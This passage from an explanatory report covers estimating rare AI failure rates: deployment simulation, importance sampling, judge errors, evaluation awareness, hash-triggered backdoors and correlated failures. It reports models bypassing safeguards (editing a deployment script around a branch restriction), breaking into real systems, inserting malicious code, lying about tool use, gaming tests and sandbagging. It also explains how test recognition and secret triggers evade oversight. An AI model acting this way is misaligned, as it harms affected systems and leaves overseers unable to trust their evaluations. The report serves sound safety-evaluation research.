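A fitted tail can miss a failure even if nobody adapts and the distribution stays the same. Suppose the 1,000 queries in the invented example are ordinary typed requests, whose risk depends on their wording. One query in 100,000 has an attached file containing a hidden instruction, and the model obeys such instructions 90% of the time.

The test has a 99% chance of including no file with hidden instructions. The ten highest scores may lie on a perfectly straight line, and extending it will give a forecast that one query in 32 million fails more than half the time. The true frequency is at least one in 100,000, more than 300 times higher. A million queries would include about ten of these files, and about nine of them would cause failures. Fitting the line differently would not help, because the scores of typed requests contain no information about hidden instructions.

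The developer would need to test about 300,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including even one such file. Thinking of the attached files in advance and testing them separately would take fewer queries, but this works only for failures that someone has imagined.

Jones and colleagues also propose monitoring the highest elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as queries arrive. This could reveal a tail rising faster than expected while the risks are still small. Monitoring would give little warning of the hidden instructions, because the first file anyone sends has a 90% chance of causing a failure.

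## Choosing realistic situations and simulating long tasks

Engineers who test cars take their reference distribution from recordings of traffic, such as lane changes around Ann Arbor. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a record of what people have asked earlier models. OpenAI has used such records to predict how often a new model will misbehave. The predictions were useful for fairly common failures in ordinary conversations, but rare failures and long tasks are much harder to simulate.

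### How an agent differs from a car

A car has one task, to reach a destination without hitting anything, and it can only steer, accelerate and brake. The laws of motion determine where it goes, so a simulator can calculate the result of a manoeuvre no car has ever made. Traffic also changes slowly, so last year's recordings still describe most of this year's driving.

People can give an AI agent any task they can put into words. One command may send an email, delete a file or start another program, and what happens next depends on software and people whose behavior no equation describes. A simulator has to produce a believable reply even to a command nobody has tried before.

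The criterion for failure is also less clear for agents than for cars, where two observers will nearly always agree on whether there was a crash. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a severity scale from 0 to 4, where level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one run at that level, a user asked the model to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so the model edited the deployment script to permit an exception. Some users would consider that a serious breach, while others might think the model had done what they asked.

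Small differences in the situation can also greatly change the failure rate. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The rate for such exercises in real use could therefore be between 0.4% and 12%, depending on how many people add that restriction.

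### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method, called deployment simulation.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message, and delete the current model's answer and everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
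4. Search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, then count how often each known kind occurs. Its share of the answers is the forecast.
5. After the release, make the same measurements on real conversations with the new model and compare.

This is direct sampling, with past conversations as the reference distribution. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore can't cover a failure like the one imagined in the previous section, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a file.

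Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, judged which answers showed these behaviours.

### How accurate the forecasts were

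Across three releases and 20 behaviours, the logarithms of the forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithms of the rates OpenAI later measured. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a forecaster who always predicted a tenth of the true rate would have a correlation of 1. The behaviours also differ greatly in frequency, so anyone who knows which ones are common can get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for predictions that each behaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model, GPT-5.2.

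The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
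| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which no one could have learned from the old rate. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they became more common. The worst error was a forecast 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something.

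Williams and colleagues said in advance that they would test whether their forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's rates. The forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average (p = 0.66). The test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases, so large errors on common behaviours worsened the score most.

The paper points out that the simulation did better where it mattered. For 8 of the 11 behaviours that had changed at least 1.5-fold, its estimate was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was. However, nobody can identify those 11 before the release, and using the old rate means predicting no change, which is bound to be wrong for behaviours selected because they changed.

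A fairer comparison is with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over the three releases, the rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the older tests did so in 7. This is a real improvement for a developer who wants to know whether a new model will be worse than the last one.

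The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They revised them on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results, and later corrected mistakes in the comparison figures. None of the three versions was clearly more accurate than using the previous model's rates as the forecast.

### Errors from the simulation and errors from the conversations

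A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people start having different conversations. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own recorded conversations. The model and the conversations were then the same as in the real service, so any difference in rates beyond chance had to come from the simulation.

Most of the largest errors did. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since corrected.

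OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeats this check with GPT-5.5. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But these figures measure how well the simulation reproduces a model already in use. OpenAI could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened, because it had since changed the method.

Outside researchers can't repeat the exercise with private conversations, so OpenAI also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short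 chats without tools, and no comparable public collection of agents' work exists.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Evaluators can often simulate a chatbot's next answer from the conversation alone. Simulating an agent is harder because its next few minutes of work may include hundreds of commands, each of which depends on files and services that have changed since the original run. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could leak or destroy data, which is the kind of harm the test is meant to predict.

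Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own employees. The second model had four aids:

- the original run, so that it could give the same reply to the same command
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could actually run many of the commands
- a database of commands and replies from other runs
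- access to online services that let it read but not change anything

To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real run and a simulated one that began the same way, and asked which was real. Without the aids, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. When GPT-5.4 also played the agent, its rates of misaligned behaviour in the simulation were close to those in real use.

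This is a good result for typical runs, but it is weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose an error message appears in one run in 10,000 and sometimes leads an agent to delete files. A simulator that never produced the message would still score almost the same. The researchers note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so the risk is realistic. The original run is also least helpful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, as it might just before a new kind of failure.

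OpenAI has since used the method to compare models. In 54,218 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, the level for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, Astra's rate of such flags could still be as high as one in 18,000 tasks of this kind.

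An earlier simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more severe unwanted actions than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. Some of the replayed tasks came from people already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction was not purely a forecast.

### Failures too rare to replay

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 12,500 times a day.

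Detecting an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would notice any new kind that appeared at least 10 times. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 2.86 in 100,000 appears 20 times on average and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. They treated that rate as the lowest the search could reliably detect.

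Catastrophes may be far rarer. If a model fails once in 10 million conversations, simulating a million conversations has about a 90% chance of producing no failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, we would need to simulate about 30 million.

As a remedy, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations likely to cause misbehaviour and then correcting for the oversampling, though they have not yet tried it. Suppose a developer has a billion stored conversations and the new model would fail in 100 of them. A program that needs little compute marks a million conversations as risky, including 90 of those 100. The developer replays all the marked conversations and a random million of the others. The marked ones produce 90 failures and the others probably none, so the estimate is 90 in a billion, only 10% too low. Direct sampling would need about a billion replays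 to be as precise.

If the program had marked only 10 of the 100 failures, the estimate would usually be 10 in a billion, ten times too low. About 9% of the time, the random million would contain one of the 90 missed failures. Because the developer replayed only one in 999 of the unmarked conversations, they would have to count that failure as 999, and the estimate would be ten times too high. The remedy is therefore useful mainly if the program can predict which conversations will make a model fail before anyone has used it. Uesato and colleagues trained such a predictor on weaker versions of an agent, but a new model's failures may have different causes.

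Proving that failures are rare is harder than estimating how rare they are. A million failure-free replays of unmarked conversations give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate in this example. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10 million takes 30 million replays, unless the developer has other evidence about how many failures the program misses.

### Why importance weights degrade over long tasks

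A developer can also skew the model's answers instead of the conversations by sampling from a less safe copy of the model, as Angell and colleagues did. This method becomes much less practical when an agent takes a thousand steps.

As in a simulated drive, the weight of a whole rollout is the product of the ratios at each step. The tools respond to a command the same way whichever model issued it, so the weight depends only on the probabilities of the agent's own commands.

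Suppose that an agent must repeatedly choose between two commands that work equally well. The original picks each one half the time, while the copy picks the first 57% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.57, or 0.88, or else by 0.5/0.43, or 1.16. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.01 nats per step, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Divergences add up over the steps, and by the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis the number of rollouts needed is roughly the exponential of the total. For 1,000 steps at 0.01 nats each, that is

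exp(1,000 × 0.01) = exp(10) ≈ 22,000

| How often the copy picks the first command | Divergence per step | Rollouts for 100 steps | Rollouts for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.01 nats | 3 | 22,000 |
| 65% | 0.05 nats | 150 | 5 × 10²¹ |

None of these choices affects whether the agent fails, so the extra rollouts only average out irrelevant differences. Reaching the last figure would take more than 160,000 years, even with a billion machines each finishing a rollout every second.

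Even 22,000 rollouts is optimistic, because at that point an estimate only starts to have the right order of magnitude. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the number of extra rollouts needed for a reliable estimate depends on how much the logarithms of the weights vary. Here their standard deviation is about 4.5, so a reliable estimate could take around 100 times as many rollouts, or 2 million. If each rollout lasts six hours, 1,000 machines would finish 22,000 in under six days but need 16 months for 2 million.

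Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the curse of horizon, a name from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018). *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that, in the worst case, the number of runs needed can grow as 2 to the power of the number of steps. Dividing the weights by their total, a common way to steady an estimate, does not remove the problem.

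*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* proposes weighting the situations that an agent visits instead of its whole path to them. If thousands of robots pass through the same doorway, the tester only needs to know how much more often the altered robots do so, not how each one got there. But a language-model agent almost never returns to the same situation, because its situation includes everything it has read and written so far. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, also found that such methods don't always reduce the variance, and gave conditions under which the methods do.

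The same products appear when developers train language models on text from a slightly different version of the model. A single agent step may contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own ratio. Zhang, Ye and Jin (2026) explain in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that weights for the full sequence are exact but vary wildly, while separate weights for each token are steadier but biased. Many training methods also limit the effect of extreme ratios. That may be acceptable when the aim is a better model, but a tester who caps the largest weights will underestimate the failure probability.

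Two supposedly identical models can also differ. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports unavoidable mismatches between the software that generates text and the software that computes that text's probabilities for training. The mismatches are small at each token, but standard guarantees based on them become useless over long sequences.

### Altering only the decisive steps

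A tester can avoid most of the problem by altering only a few steps, as Feng and colleagues did with traffic.

Suppose an agent works normally for 400 steps and then meets a safeguard that blocks its task. The original model disables the safeguard in 1 of 10,000 runs, and disabling it leads to serious damage one time in five, so the true failure probability is 2 in 100,000. If the tester makes the agent disable the safeguard half the time and changes nothing else, about 100 of 1,000 rollouts end in damage, each with a weight of 0.0002. Direct sampling would need more than 5 million rollouts for the same precision. The unaltered steps add nothing to the divergence, however long the task is.

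But the tester has to know which step matters. Damage that begins at some other step will occur only at its natural rate, so 1,000 rollouts will probably miss it. Some failures may have no single decisive step. An agent could widen its own permissions through 50 small choices, each of which looks reasonable. If the tester alters all 50 slightly, they have to multiply many ratios together again, though fewer than before.

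The staged methods described earlier need only a score that rises as the agent gets closer to causing harm, not these ratios. But copying an agent's promising run means saving the agent's files and the state of every service it uses. Simulated tools make this easier if the simulator can save its own state.

### New abilities and changing use

Old conversations can reveal new misbehaviour if people were already making the kind of request that provokes it. WildChat's conversations end more than a year before GPT-5.1 introduced calculator hacking, yet GPT-5.1 did it about as often when given WildChat's messages as in real use. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of a simulated release would have caught this behaviour in advance, but this is their only example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

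Old records are much less informative about requests that nobody had a reason to make. People don't ask a chatbot to manage their accounts overnight if it stops working when they close the window. In late September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents built on that model. Messages to an ordinary chatbot contain few examples of what people will ask such an agent to do or what it will encounter between their messages. Sampling some old conversations more heavily than others can't fill this gap, because importance weighting only works for situations that appear in them.

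A small amount of new use can dominate the total risk. Suppose that replaying old conversations gives a failure probability of one in a million, and the estimate is exactly right for those conversations. After the release, 2% of use involves a new ability that fails once in 10,000 times. The overall failure probability is then

0.98 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.02 × 1/10,000 ≈ 3 in a million

or three times the forecast.

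People's habits also change when a model gains no new abilities. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week with a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also updating system prompts during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. The researchers had used records from long periods and concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

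Replaying one answer at a time also can't show how users will react to the new answer. Someone who gets a more capable answer may follow it with a more ambitious request, which the old conversation doesn't contain. In early experiments, simulating several exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those experiments compared fairly similar models.

A developer can write test scenarios for a new ability before its release and measure how often the model fails in them. To include the result in an overall failure probability, the developer must also guess how often people will use the ability and for what. If the guessed frequency is ten times too low, the ability's contribution to the estimate will also be ten times too low, no matter how many scenarios the developer runs.

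## Faulty judges, recognised tests and failures shared by many copies

An estimate of a small failure probability can be badly wrong even if the developer predicts the mix of future uses perfectly. The judge may misclassify answers, the model may behave differently in tests than in deployment, and many copies of the model may fail at once.

### When the judge errs more often than the model

A judge can flag a harmless answer or miss a harmful one. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless answers it flags, and the detection rate is the share of real failures it flags. If p is the true failure probability, then

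flagged rate = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate

Suppose a model fails once in a million answers, and the judge catches every failure but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless answers. The judge will flag about 1,001 of a million answers, only one of which is a failure. A developer who reports the flagged rate as the failure probability will overstate it by a factor of about 1,000.

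The judge's false alarms also distort comparisons between models. With the same judge, a model that fails 100 times in a million has a flagged rate of about 1,100 in a million. It fails 100 times as often as the first model, but its flagged rate is only about 10% higher. If its writing style set off 20% fewer false alarms, it would appear safer than the first model.

In principle, a developer can correct for the judge's errors by solving the formula for p:

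p = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

But the false alarm rate then has to be known more precisely than one in a million. Measuring a rate of one in 1,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes a billion answers known to be harmless, and that standard error would still be as large as p.

Importance sampling can magnify a single false alarm. In the earlier example of an altered copy that begins half of its answers with "Sure", the copy's refusals have a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 1,000 answers, that error adds about 0.002 to an estimate that should be 0.00005, making the result about 40 times too high. Staged methods have a related weakness when a judge supplies the severity score, because harmless runs that the judge rates as dangerous pass each stage and may make up most of the final set.

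Missed failures lower the estimated failure rate and can make a model seem to improve. If a model keeps failing 20 times in a million while the detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, the number of detected failures drops from 16 to 8.

That could happen as models change. Williams and colleagues note that judges often detect deception by reading the model's written reasoning, and that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to obscure their intent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are already weakening. Losing the reasoning may not matter for every kind of failure. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the judge in their test on public chats, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due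 to chance.

### What human review can recover

People can read the flagged answers and discard the false alarms. In the example, they would read 1,001 answers for each real failure. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 flagged answers. At a minute each, that would take roughly 1,700 hours, which is expensive but possible.

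The reviewers never see a failure that the judge didn't flag, so if the judge misses half of the failures, the estimate will be half the true rate, however careful the reviewers are. Finding the missed failures means reading unflagged answers, and only one in 2 million of those is a failure. One person would need about 25 years of full-time work to read 3 million of them. If that person found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in a million on the rate of missed failures, which is twice the true rate.

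Planting known failures among the answers takes less work. If the judge flags 90 of 100 planted failures, the developer can divide the number of confirmed failures by 0.9 to account for those the judge missed. The accuracy of this correction depends on how closely the planted failures resemble natural ones, and people tend to plant the kinds they already know how to recognise.

Using two judges can also help estimate how many failures were missed. Suppose one judge finds 60 failures, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second judge found half of the failures that the first one found. If it also found half of all failures, there are 100 in total. The two lists contain 80 different failures, so both judges missed about 20. This works only if the judges' mistakes are unrelated. If all 50 failures on the shorter list were also on the longer one, the same calculation would give a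 total of 60, even if both judges had missed another 40 of a kind that neither recognises. Two language models trained on similar text could easily miss the same kinds of failure.

A search can also miss failures because the judge never received the records that contain them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth was in a further set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which Anthropic had overlooked until it was collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

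Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known cases again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is reassuring about the number of transcripts covered, but it is weaker evidence about the detection rate. A scan that catches only 47% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the scan, and all of them came from tests built by the same outside partner. Other kinds of incident might be harder to spot.

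### Tests that a model can recognise

Importance weights correct for testing some situations more often than they occur in real use. They assume that the model would do the same thing in a given situation whether or not it is a test. If the test changes the model's behaviour, no weight can correct for the change, because the tester never observes what the model would have done outside the test.

In 2015, regulators exposed software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test and reduced exhaust emissions during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would have given a more precise estimate of emissions during the test, but not of emissions on the road.

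Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 for real conversations, simulated ones made by replaying old messages, and six groups of traditional tests. They gave each finished conversation to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2, which they call a detector, and asked whether it came from real use or a test. Other automated monitors searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for any reasoning about how its work would be overseen. The table includes four of the six groups of tests.

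| Conversations | Detector's answer was "test" | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics test | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

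Across all six groups, the detector labelled 98.9 to 100% of the conversations as tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The detector's figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model may be able to do so without considering the question while it works, let alone acting on the answer. On SWE-Bench the detector was right every time, but the monitor found no reasoning about an alignment test. The tests for scheming are more worrying, because about a quarter of their runs contained such reasoning. Williams and colleagues also found that this reasoning was judged to affect the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in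 simulated use.

A worst case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever the detector would answer "test", and otherwise fails with probability q. Its failure probability is then

real use: (1 − 0.0538) × q = 0.946q

simulated use: (1 − 0.0512) × q = 0.949q

traditional tests, at 98.9% recognition: 0.011q

The simulation would give nearly the right answer, while the traditional tests would give an answer about 85 times too low. In the tests for reward hacking, where recognition was 100%, the model would never fail. A tester could hardly fix this by comparing recognised tests with unrecognised ones, because the detector failed to recognise only about one of roughly 10,000 runs of the tests for scheming.

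The best response so far is therefore to build tests from real use and check the forecasts after release, but this works less well for rare failures. The close match between real and simulated use is an average over hundreds of thousands of mostly ordinary conversations. A simulated emergency could look artificial without noticeably changing that average, and a forecast can't be checked after release if the failures are too rare to count.

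Believing that a situation is only a test can also make a model more dangerous. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, and it broke into real systems.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might weaken the assessment of the model's alignment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is also hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests.

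### A trigger that no tester can produce

Someone could tamper with a model so that it becomes harmful only after reading a secret password. The model would store a 256-bit cryptographic hash of the password, not the password itself, and compare it with the hash of each line it reads. Anyone who found the stored hash would still be unable to work out the password.

The chance that a random line matches is about one in 10⁷⁷, so random sampling will not find the trigger. A very small estimate of the failure rate would be correct for random prompts, but the person who knows the password can send it at any time, and the model will fail whenever they do. The true risk depends on that person's plans, which the reference distribution does not include.

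More ordinary triggers raise the same difficulty. A model might behave well until it reads news from after its release. Testers have to invent that news because the real headlines don't exist yet, and the model may be able to tell the difference.

ARC responds by proposing activation extrapolation, which works from the model's internals and doesn't need a prompt that triggers the failure. Testers would apply it to a distribution of prompts wide enough to give a nonzero probability to any input the model might receive in use. If the estimated probability of failure can be written as a smooth function of the model's parameters, developers could also train the model to lower it.

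This might work for the news trigger, because a wide enough distribution could include texts that resemble future news. An accurate estimate for the password would be one in 10⁷⁷, which looks much like the estimate for a harmless model. The tester would have to notice that the model contains a mechanism for checking passwords, no matter how rarely random text would set it off.

ARC also discusses latent adversarial training, which changes the activations directly and looks for changes that lead to harmful outputs. In the example, a tester might switch the result of the comparison from "no match" to "match" and see what the model does next, without learning the password. But there may be no prompt that could cause the altered activations. A harmful output is therefore a reason to investigate, but it neither proves that the model would fail in use nor provides a failure probability.

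### A thousand separate failures or one shared failure

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each ordering medicines for a different pharmacy. Each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of placing a badly wrong order. If the copies fail independently, the company can expect about one failure a day over 1,000 days, and the worst day will probably have five or six.

Now suppose the copies share a flaw that appears when the wholesaler changes its website in a certain way, which happens on one day in 1,000. Each copy's failure probability is the same as before, and the company can again expect 1,000 failures over 1,000 days, but they all come on the same morning. Staff who can correct ten orders a day would easily keep up with the independent failures, but the shared failure would leave 990 pharmacies with the wrong medicines.

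Shared flaws also make a test look much larger than it is. If the company runs all 1,000 copies for 100 days without a failure, it might count 100,000 clean trials and calculate an upper bound of 3 in 100,000. But the website could have changed on only 100 days, so the bound should be 3 in 100. A test of this length has a 90% chance of missing the shared flaw, even though the true failure probability is 33 times the first bound.

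Copies don't have to fail in perfect unison for this to matter. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two copies, then n copies provide as much information about the failure rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Take a correlation of 0.01. When one copy fails, the chance that any other given copy fails on the same day rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. That sounds minor, but 1,000 copies are then worth only about 91 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about ten.

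Language models can fail together in many ways. All copies of a model have the same parameters, so a web page that misleads one is likely to mislead the rest, and a bad update affects every copy that installs it. Agents can also influence one another. In Vaid's experiment, agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted were far more likely to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that test agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another. In a post excerpted in PulseAugur's *AI risk reports must account for deployment-time misalignment spread*, Alex Mallen warns that an AI with largely benign motivations at release could develop widespread dangerous ones during use. Tests of separate copies before release would not detect this change.

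A developer can respond by treating the whole fleet as the system under test. Each trial is then a day on which all the copies run together, and the developer estimates the chance that more than, say, ten of them fail. This takes far more computing per trial, but it measures the harm people care about. Developers can also limit how many copies a flaw reaches, for example by giving an update to 1% of users first. A gradual release helps with flaws that appear quickly, but not with a trigger such as a date, which reaches every copy at once.

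Adding a second model to check the first is a common safeguard, but its value depends on the two models failing independently. If an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks and the checking model independently misses 1% of failures, one harmful action per million tasks gets through. If the checking model shares the agent's weaknesses and misses half of its failures, 50 per million get through. A fixed rule that blocks large orders would be cruder, but it is less likely to fail for the same reason as the agent.

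### Low risk because of limited ability

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how little of the case for low risk currently comes from statistics about behaviour. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

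The reasoning can be written as a product. Over a year, the risk that a model deliberately causes a catastrophe is

chance that it tries × chance that it succeeds, if it tries

If a model's chance of success is at most one in 10,000, so is the risk, even if the model is certain to try, so the developer doesn't have to measure its intentions. But if a more capable successor would succeed half of the time, the developer would need to show that the chance of it trying is below one in 5,000 to keep the risk at one in 10,000.

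Running the model more often can't establish that, because every run shares the same training. That training either produced hidden dangerous aims or it didn't, and 15,000 clean runs may not show which if the model recognises tests. Independent trials would require separately trained models. Anthropic does argue partly from its experience with earlier models. If 30 earlier models had all turned out well, and each counted as an independent trial, the rule of three would still allow a 10% chance that the next one is misaligned. Anthropic therefore combines this experience with other evidence, including experiments with deliberately adversarial training.

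The argument from limited ability also has weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models grow. A model that recognises a capability test might also underperform on purpose, and evaluators would then underestimate its chance of success too.

The argument from limited capabilities can also become outdated quickly. METR relied partly on it in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. By November 2026, METR still agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).
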